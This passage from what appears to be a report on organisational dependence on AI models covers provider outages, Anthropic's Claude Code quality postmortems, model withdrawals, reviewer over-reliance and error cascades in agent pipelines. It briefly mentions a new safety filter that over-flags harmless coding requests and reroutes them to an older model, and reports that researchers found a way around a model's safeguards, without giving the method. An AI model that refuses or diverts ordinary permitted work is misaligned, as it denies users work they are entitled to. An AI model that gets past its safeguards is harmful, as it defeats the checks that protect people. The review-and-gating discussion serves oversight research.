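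The published availability figures allow a rough check on whether the overlapping outages on 3 September could have been a coincidence. If ChatGPT and Claude's website failed independently, they would be down at the same time for about 2.8 minutes every 90 days. Outages last longer than that, so this is equivalent to one 34-minute overlap, the length of OpenAI's routing error, about every three years. An accidental overlap between the two would be unusual but believable, and it is more likely if faults cluster in busy hours, as they probably do. The calculation leaves out Grok, for which no comparable figure is available.

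Failover could spread an outage between providers that share no equipment. When one provider fails, thousands of customers' programs may automatically send their requests to another. Tauschek warns that this sudden surge could overload the backup. If so, a growing share of downtime will affect several providers at once as more companies adopt failover.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A decline in quality is harder for customers to notice than an outage. In March and April 2026, Claude Code kept running but performed worse, and Anthropic took weeks to establish why. In its April postmortem (a report on what went wrong in an incident), the company traced users' complaints to three separate changes. All three affected Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build their own agents.

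On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and at the high setting it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Anthropic announced the change within the program, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

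On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code. The software normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, engineers wanted to delete this reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but the software kept deleting it at every later turn. As Claude lost more of this record, it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The bug probably also used up customers' usage limits faster, because each deletion prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed.

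Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from employees who tried to reproduce it. The investigation took more than a week, and the fix came on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had tested this for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. During the investigation, it ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A drop this small is hard to detect without many test tasks.

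Because the changes overlapped and reached different users, the complaints looked like ordinary grumbling at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 234,760 tool calls from Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code without reading it first. The postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described are consistent with it. A user quoted in the article pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the model directly, but in an automated pipeline it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

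The model never changed, and the API was unaffected. Teams that called the API from their own harness would have avoided all three problems, but fixing the model version would not have protected teams that used Anthropic's harness. If a researcher had measured Claude Code's performance in February and again in late March, the difference could have reflected a changed effort setting, and possibly a bug, even though the model name was the same.

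### Faults on the provider's servers

A company that writes its own harness can still receive worse answers, because it does not control the servers that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three server-side faults that made answers worse.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

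Even an error rate of 0.8% can matter to an agent that makes many calls. If errors were random, an agent that made 50 calls per task would encounter at least one in about a third of its tasks. This fault probably affected fewer tasks but did more damage to each, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so that a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. The last fault was in the software that picks the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. In the accountant's case, where "benign" had a probability of 73% and "malicious" had the rest, this would have changed the verdict to "malicious". The bug appeared only under certain conditions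 that had nothing to do with picking tokens, such as which operations had run before it, and a workaround added in December 2024 hid it until engineers removed that workaround.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. As in 2026, users noticed first, and the company struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback.

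The same model could also behave differently depending on who sold it. The token faults affected only Anthropic's own service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who tested the model through one seller and deployed it through another could not assume that the test results would still apply.

### When a provider withdraws a model

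Providers regularly retire old models to free up hardware for new ones. In March 2023, OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would shut down its programming model Codex (not the later agent of the same name). Many published studies had used the model. After researchers objected, OpenAI kept it available to them through a special access programme.

When a provider retires a model, a company that has tuned its workflow to that model has to redo much of the tuning. It must revise the instructions, reset any thresholds and test the whole pipeline again. Even the provider finds this difficult. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, and the harmful instruction on length was part of that work. A company with months of notice can run both models on the same cases before it switches, but a company with three days' notice will probably have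 to switch before it can find the differences.

For research, the loss can be permanent. The political scientist who labelled 200,000 posts can still repeat her statistical analysis after the provider retires the model, if she saved its labels and her own hand labels. But nobody can rerun the labelling to check it, or use the same model to label next year's posts. If she continues with a new model, she will need a new hand-labelled sample to correct its labels. Using an open-weight model and keeping a copy of it avoids this problem.

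Governments can also end access without notice. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Three days later, a US government order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models would go offline for every customer. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

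The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained a new filter to block the method. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the suspension. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

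The suspension probably did little damage to established pipelines, because customers had used the models for only three days. The same order would do far more harm if it covered a model that companies had used for a year. Adding a second American provider might not solve the problem. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the two companies' models shared a legal risk even where they used different data centres.

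Fable 5 also came back with different behaviour and terms. The new filter more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the system sends any blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When a security team audits code with Fable 5, the older model may therefore assess the code that looks most like an attack. Users receive a notice of the switch, but a harness that keeps only the verdict would discard the notice. The switch could also bias a study's results, because the rerouted requests are not a random sample. On several subscription plans, customers could use the model within their normal weekly limits only until 7 July and then had to pay with usage credits.

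A provider can also stop selling to a customer for business reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct sales of Claude to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, while the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it got less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still buy some capacity from companies that resold Claude, but not enough for all its users.

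Anthropic still sold access to Claude, so developers who called its API directly could keep using it. But Windsurf's users had tuned their instructions to Claude inside Windsurf's harness, and they had no contract with Anthropic on which to base an objection. A researcher who had evaluated Claude in Windsurf would have had trouble repeating the study, even though both products still existed.

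## Dependence of people: review, over-reliance and skill

Organisations usually count on people to catch a model's mistakes and to take over when the model is unavailable. Both jobs get harder once the model does the first pass. An analyst who triages an alert by hand has to form her own view of it, but if a model has already marked the alert "benign" and explained why, she has to find a reason to disagree. She may also have forty more alerts to review.

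### Following bad advice and missing what the model missed

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Liu and Gao, who found that models also defer to their tools, draw on this research to distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst closes an alert about an accountant's stolen password because a model called it harmless. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a code reviewer might address all of a model's comments on a change but never look at the function the model passed over.

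Omissions are probably harder to prevent, because the reviewer has no claim to doubt. A survey respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers industrial plants and aircraft where a computer handles normal running and a person is supposed to watch it and take over in an emergency. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the harder ones to the operators. Operators take over only when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running does. But they have had less practice than operators who run the plant by hand, and skills fade without use.

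Bainbridge argued that instruction cannot fully replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them manually, and that later staff would not have those skills.

Monitoring the computer is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, she cannot check those decisions in detail as they are made and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems,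 which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

A security analyst has an advantage over a plant operator because the alert doesn't change while she reads the logs, although the attacker may continue the attack. She is worse off in another way, because a language model often fails silently. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, with alarms to call the operator.

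### Experiments with wrong or incomplete output

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments that Shaw and Nave ran with 1,372 people. The participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Accurate advice improved their results, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how well they checked the work.

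The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The political scientist who uses 500 hand labels per party to remove her model's bias will probably accept some of the model's mistakes if she sees its labels before choosing her own. Her labels will then differ too little from the model's, and her correction will leave part of the bias in place.

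The best experiment on code review, by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024), tested ordinary, imperfect help, with no deliberately false advice. They planted 48 faults in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some reviews started without help, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review that listed every planted fault and that the developers believed was automatic.

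The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They looked mainly at the places it had pointed to, whereas developers working alone commented on a much wider range of the code. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor issues they found but not the number of serious ones. They saved no time, even with the perfect list, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

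Today's models would surely write better reviews than GPT-4 did, which might change the result for serious faults. The finding about attention seems more likely to hold, since it also appeared with the perfect list. In October, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cited the experiment as a caution against trusting automated reviews too much. In the same month, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) listed reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as subjects for future studies.

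Experts doing their own work seem to resist bad advice better than the puzzle experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found none. Thirteen studies are not many, but the pattern makes sense because experts have a reason to care about mistakes and the knowledge to spot them, although that knowledge will help them less if they have only ten seconds per case.

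### What security staff fear

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They used a short survey to select people who had worked with language models. In each interview, participants rated five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. They rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could let an attack through. The head of security at one large company said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

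A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager described how people could fall into this habit without deciding to. A model works for them in daily life, so they start using it in their jobs, where it also works. One day they skip the review because that is easier, and then they skip it again. Other participants blamed inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and the persuasive wording of wrong answers. Some felt less responsible for a decision they had shared with a machine.

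Some also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If they are right, a centre that gives the model to its junior analysts because they benefit from it most cannot rely on those analysts to catch the errors.

The participants named more countermeasures than they used. Most described having people check the output before it takes effect, and some already did this. Others suggested having a second model check the first, training staff to be aware of the problem, or requiring the model to give reasons and sources. Nearly all mentioned retrieval, which gives the model relevant records from the organisation's own systems, but only one had used it.

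A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. This is sensible up to a point, since a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted quarter of an hour. But at the hypothetical centre with 10,000 alerts, 117 of the 127 escalated alerts were already false. Doubling the false alarms would nearly double the analysts' reading, perhaps to catch a fraction of one extra attack. It would also add to the exhaustion that they name as a cause of over-reliance.

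These interviews are good evidence of how checking can lapse, but not of how often it does. The researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list of risks, and people who volunteer to talk about language models may not be typical of security staff.

### When changes triple and review hours do not

Even a reviewer with no automation bias at all needs time. Suppose a software team makes 40 changes a week and has 20 hours for reviewing them, which is 30 minutes per change. One change in ten contains a serious defect, and reviewers catch 75% of these. If N is the number of changes, d the share with a defect and c the share of defects that reviewers catch, the number of defects that get through is

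N × d × (1 − c)

or 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 a week.

The team then adopts coding agents and makes 120 changes of the same quality each week. Total review time stays at 20 hours a week, so each change gets 10 minutes. The result depends on how much reviewers can still catch in that time.

| Changes a week | Minutes per change | Share of defects caught | Defects passed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 75% | 1 |
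| 120 | 10 | 92% | 1 |
| 120 | 10 | 75% | 3 |
| 120 | 10 | 50% | 6 |
| 120 | 10 | 37% | 7.6 |
| 120 | 10 | 25% | 9 |

To keep the number at one a week, reviewers would have to catch 92% of defects in a third of the time, which is hard to believe. The 37% rests on the simple assumption that each minute of reading finds the same fraction of the remaining defects. If 30 minutes leaves 25% of defects unfound, 10 minutes leaves the cube root of 0.25, or 63%. Real reviewers may do better if they go straight to the risky lines, or worse if they need the first ten minutes to understand the change.

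Hiring enough reviewers to restore 30 minutes per change would still let three defects a week through, because there are three times as many to catch. With 10 minutes per change and a 37% catch rate, the defect rate in the agents' code would have to fall from 10% to about 1.3% to bring missed defects back to one a week.

A common response is to require approval from a senior engineer. Amazon's mandatory peer review for production access is a related rule. If the team's senior engineers can spare 10 hours a week between them and must approve all 120 changes, they have five minutes for each. On the same assumption, they catch 21% of what the first reviewers missed, so the number missed each week falls from 7.6 to 6. The 21% is probably optimistic, since the senior engineers can see that a colleague has already approved the change.

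The team could instead spend 30 minutes on each of the 20 riskiest changes and skip the rest. If those 20 contain half of all the defects, the number falls to 4.7. If the team is no better than chance at identifying risky changes, the number is 6.6, which is worse than spreading the time across all the changes.

The arithmetic doesn't account for what senior engineers know. A junior reviewer could have read the online shop's refund code all afternoon without finding the mistake, but someone who had worked on the acquisition might have caught it in a minute. Senior approval can therefore be a safeguard for a limited set of changes, such as those that affect payments or delete data. If it is required for every change, most changes will be approved without much scrutiny. It also depends on the company continuing to have engineers with that knowledge.

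### Learning with and without the model

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when a model helps them. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what given pieces of code do and why code fails.

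The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and probably learned from resolving them on their own. The assistant did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

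Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the more able developers may have asked better questions.

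Three other experiments from 2026 used different tasks:

- Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had adults solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 at hand, then removed it without warning for the last three. Their first version found a gap of 17 points, but it had screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group. A second version with a fairer screening test reduced the gap to 6 points.
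- Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year students three coding tasks with either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about it.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The students allowed to use AI did better on a test straight afterwards and kept part of the lead a week later.

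| Experiment | People | Test without AI | Had used AI | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Quiz, straight afterwards | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, second version | 585 adults | Fractions, straight afterwards | 71% | 77% |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | Recall, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Knowledge test, a week later | 54% | 50% |

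The gain in the last row is not quite statistically significant, but Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

A plausible reason for the mixed results is that AI can either explain the work or do it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. In the essay experiment, students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week. People chose how to use the tool in both studies, so a randomized trial gives stronger evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one with about a thousand school students, in which some were given an ordinary GPT-4 tutor and others a version that offered hints instead of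 solutions. Compared with having no AI, the ordinary tutor lowered later exam scores by 17%, while the hint version caused no detectable loss.

This is a problem for pipelines because an agent that takes a task and returns a finished result gives people little reason to ask how it works. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of skill with such agents than with the chat assistant in their study.

Most of these experiments measure what people learn in an hour or less. The evidence on whether experienced staff lose existing skills is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else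 may have caused it. Contractor and Reyes mention a more encouraging result for patent lawyers. Senior lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant than they had before, though junior lawyers did not.

Developers report that AI changes which skills they practise. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they said that with AI they less often step through code with a debugger, read documentation or review other people's changes, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. Fan concludes that no existing study can establish whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

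### Which remedies have evidence

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions of it failed to reduce the bias. Cognitive forcing should also help against omissions, because a reviewer who reads the code first chooses for herself where to look.

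The drawback is that the reviewer does the whole job, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save. A team with 10 minutes per change cannot review every change this way, but it could do so for payment code and a random sample of the rest.

Another remedy is to make the model's claims easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact log entry might meet that condition, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning does not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. However, the claim that is easy to check must also be the one that matters. The accountant's calendar entry is easy to confirm but does nothing to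 establish who logged in. Sources also don't help with a problem that the model never mentioned.

The case for regular practice without the model rests more on reasoning than on direct tests of such practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The experiments on learning support the idea indirectly, since people who worked through problems themselves often did better later when working alone. None of those experiments tested whether an hour of manual work each week maintains an expert's skills. Outage drills would also provide some practice, but probably too rarely to maintain a skill.

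A security centre could keep its analysts in practice by hiding the model's verdict on a few alerts until they have recorded their own. In the university trial, a ticket took about 16 minutes by hand, so two such alerts per shift would take each analyst roughly half an hour.

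## How an error passes from one stage to the next

When a reviewer overlooks a model's mistake, the next stage builds on it. The harm depends on how many stages are left and what each does with the mistake.

### The simplest model

Suppose a pipeline has n stages and each gives a right output with probability p. If nothing corrects a mistake, the final result is right with probability

pⁿ

If each stage has a 98% chance of being correct, the final result has about a 90% chance of being correct after five stages but only 67% after 20. This calculation assumes that all stages are equally reliable, that a mistake at one stage doesn't make a mistake at another more likely, that any single mistake spoils the result, and that no later stage corrects a mistake.

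If a gate after each stage catches and corrects three quarters of the mistakes made there, the error rate per stage falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the 20-stage pipeline is right 90% of the time. A single gate at the end does just as well if it catches three quarters of the wrong results and somebody then fixes them.

| Stages | No gates | Gate after every stage | One gate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
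| 5 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 92% |

The end gate causes more rework, because it sends back whole results after all 20 stages have run, but in this model it is no less accurate. The main argument for early gates is therefore that mistakes can become harder to recognise as they pass through the stages, an effect the formula leaves out.

Over very long chains, the formula is merciless. A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong will typically fail after about 100 steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got around this by correcting at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate model call chose each move, and the system kept asking for answers until one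 answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the system has roughly a one in three chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%. The real system used fairly small models and finished without an error.

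Voting works here because each step is tiny, its answers are easy to compare, and the right answer is the most likely one. If a model usually gets a step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The accountant's alert may well be such a case, since the calendar entry misleads the model the same way each time.

### Real chains of edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides a way to test the formula. The researchers had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields and then undo each edit. A model that made no errors would return the original document. In one case, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again.

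Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, scored 96.8% after one edit and its reversal. If every such pair had lowered its score by the same proportion, it would have scored 72% after ten pairs, but it scored 80.9%. The same calculation was further off for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.1% against a predicted 55%.

One likely reason is that the average hides large differences between documents. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% per pair, the average score would be 96.8% after one pair but 76% after ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in 11 of the 52 fields and much worse in others. A company that wants to know how its own documents would fare should therefore test those documents. The test should include many edits, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one pair (91.5% and 91.1%) but ended at 48% and 64%.

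A model's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely if they stay in its context, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found. Showing the model less of its own history helped, but asking it to check itself did not solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer.

Even so, long tasks remain difficult for recent models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a chain of physical events. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with a few. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the decline depends on the harness as well as the model.

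### From a wrong figure to an approved conclusion

A later stage can correct a mistake, repeat it, amplify it or turn it into something else. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates the last of these with a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns them into prose, and the Reviewer checks the result. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

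In the paper's example, the Researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing could find this mistake in a minute. The Analyst then calculates that costs rose by 8.3% over the year, which a reader would need two figures and a calculation to check. The report is now also wrong about the direction of the change. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of $65.7 billion the year before, and from that level, costs of $63.1 billion would be a fall of 4%.

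The Writer attributes "significant cost headwinds" to supply chain disruptions, so the report now explains an increase that never happened. The Reviewer has no access to the filing and can check only whether the text is consistent, which it is, so it approves the report as well reasoned.

### The Snowball experiment

To measure how often this happens, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions about real company filings and inserted 346 wrong numbers into the Researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, judging without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's text, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's.

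The decline probably overstates how well the errors were hidden. Each stage's percentage is a share of all 346 errors, so an error that the Writer left out seems to count as undetected. In a later run without checks, about 39% of the errors were missing from the final report.

A better judge would help only to a limited extent. Five models looked for errors in the Researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see, and the best model found 87% of them. It caught 98% of the wrong percentages but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Wrong dollar amounts are harder to catch because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are, so a checker needs the source to rule out such an error.

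The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements: no checks, a final check after the Reviewer, and a gate at each of the three handoffs. Both the final check and the gates were conventional programs that compared numbers with reference figures. The gates also passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No checks | Final check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
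| Inserted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked. The lower quality score matters little, since the scoring did not measure whether the numbers were true. In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the next agent deleted the wrong figure and left a gap instead of adding the correct one.

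Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the final check could only detect errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. A final check that could send the report back might have done far better. In the first experiment, a program with reference figures still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the last stage's text.

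The gates also had a reliable set of reference figures, an advantage few real pipelines could match. Some figures can be looked up in the filings, but a gate in a security centre has no list of correct verdicts. The models were small and are now old, so the rates will have changed.

### Why the gates' rates don't multiply

The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar treat the remainders as the chances of escaping each gate and multiply them, as in the simplest model:

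0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The product predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, but they measured 16.2%. They attribute the difference to changes in how the numbers were written. A more basic problem is that the product treats the gates as independent. They all run the same program with the same reference figures, so they tend to miss the same errors. Together the three gates flagged only 76.9% of the errors, barely more than the first one alone, and missed the other 23.1%. The share that survived was lower than that only because the agents dropped some errors without being prompted.

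The low figure for the third gate also understates how well it worked. The figure is a share of all 346 errors, but only about 25% of them were still in the text when that gate ran, and it caught roughly four in ten of those. This weakens the case for Singh and Pawar's advice that teams with limited resources leave the gate out.

The second gate may have mattered more than its overlap with the first suggests. After the first gate, 70% of the errors still appeared in the Analyst's text, presumably because the Analyst often kept figures the gate had flagged. The share fell to 25% only after the second gate flagged many of the same figures again. Singh and Pawar did not test the first gate on its own, so nobody knows how much of the benefit it would have provided.

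### Visible and hidden errors

An agent is much more likely to recover from an obvious error. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a chain of sums in which each step used the previous result, and introduced five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each. When a calculation tool failed, the model did the sum itself and always reached the right answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation and finished correctly in 30% of the runs. The other three faults were corrupted context, conflicting results from other agents, and acting too early. None of them produced an obvious failure, and the model never reached the right answer in these runs.

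Each of these hidden faults spoiled every later stage. Retrying didn't help, because the model repeated the calculation with the same faulty input. When Chen and colleagues gave the model a trusted value from before the fault and permission to correct what it found, it recovered in 67% of the runs, compared with 8% when it had the same permission but no trusted value.

The error spread partly because of the test's design. In a chain of sums, a wrong number makes the next one wrong, whereas a wrong figure in a report may do no harm if nobody uses it. The test also used a single model to simulate a team. The contrast between visible and hidden faults is more robust, since it held for both a weaker and a stronger Claude model. It also held when Chen and colleagues presented the same sums as a loan application, though recovery from tool failures then fell to 70%.

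Some errors are visible at first and become hidden at a handoff. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether she can approve a laptop for a contractor, and the search finds rules for employees but very little about contractors. The system records that its evidence is thin. If that record reaches the next component, it can trigger another search or a human review. But if the next component accepts only "allowed" or "not allowed", the record is lost and later stages can't recover it.

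The harness in the accountant's case did the same thing when it passed on the verdict and left the explanation in a log. A confidence score doesn't fully solve this, because its meaning can change between stages. A score of 0.9 might measure the model's confidence in its wording, but the next program might treat it as a 90% chance that the policy allows the purchase.

### When a chain reduces errors

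Work sometimes improves as it passes along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims and scored how far the claims lacked factual support. In the three-model chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

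In the same study, the next model corrected or weakened 54.6% of individual claims and made 7.3% worse. It deleted or overcorrected another 15.2%, which may have been true. These deletions and overcorrections could explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while unsupported claims became less common.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the chain. Each model's average matches the average for one position to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 last. If Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would have fallen even if no model had corrected another.

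The result is still compatible with the Snowball experiment. In these chains, each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were common in its training data, so it could recognise a false claim about photosynthesis from its own knowledge. The agents in the financial pipeline received only the previous agent's text and had no other source for Boeing's costs. A later stage can correct an error only if it has some way to check the claim that doesn't depend on the earlier stages.

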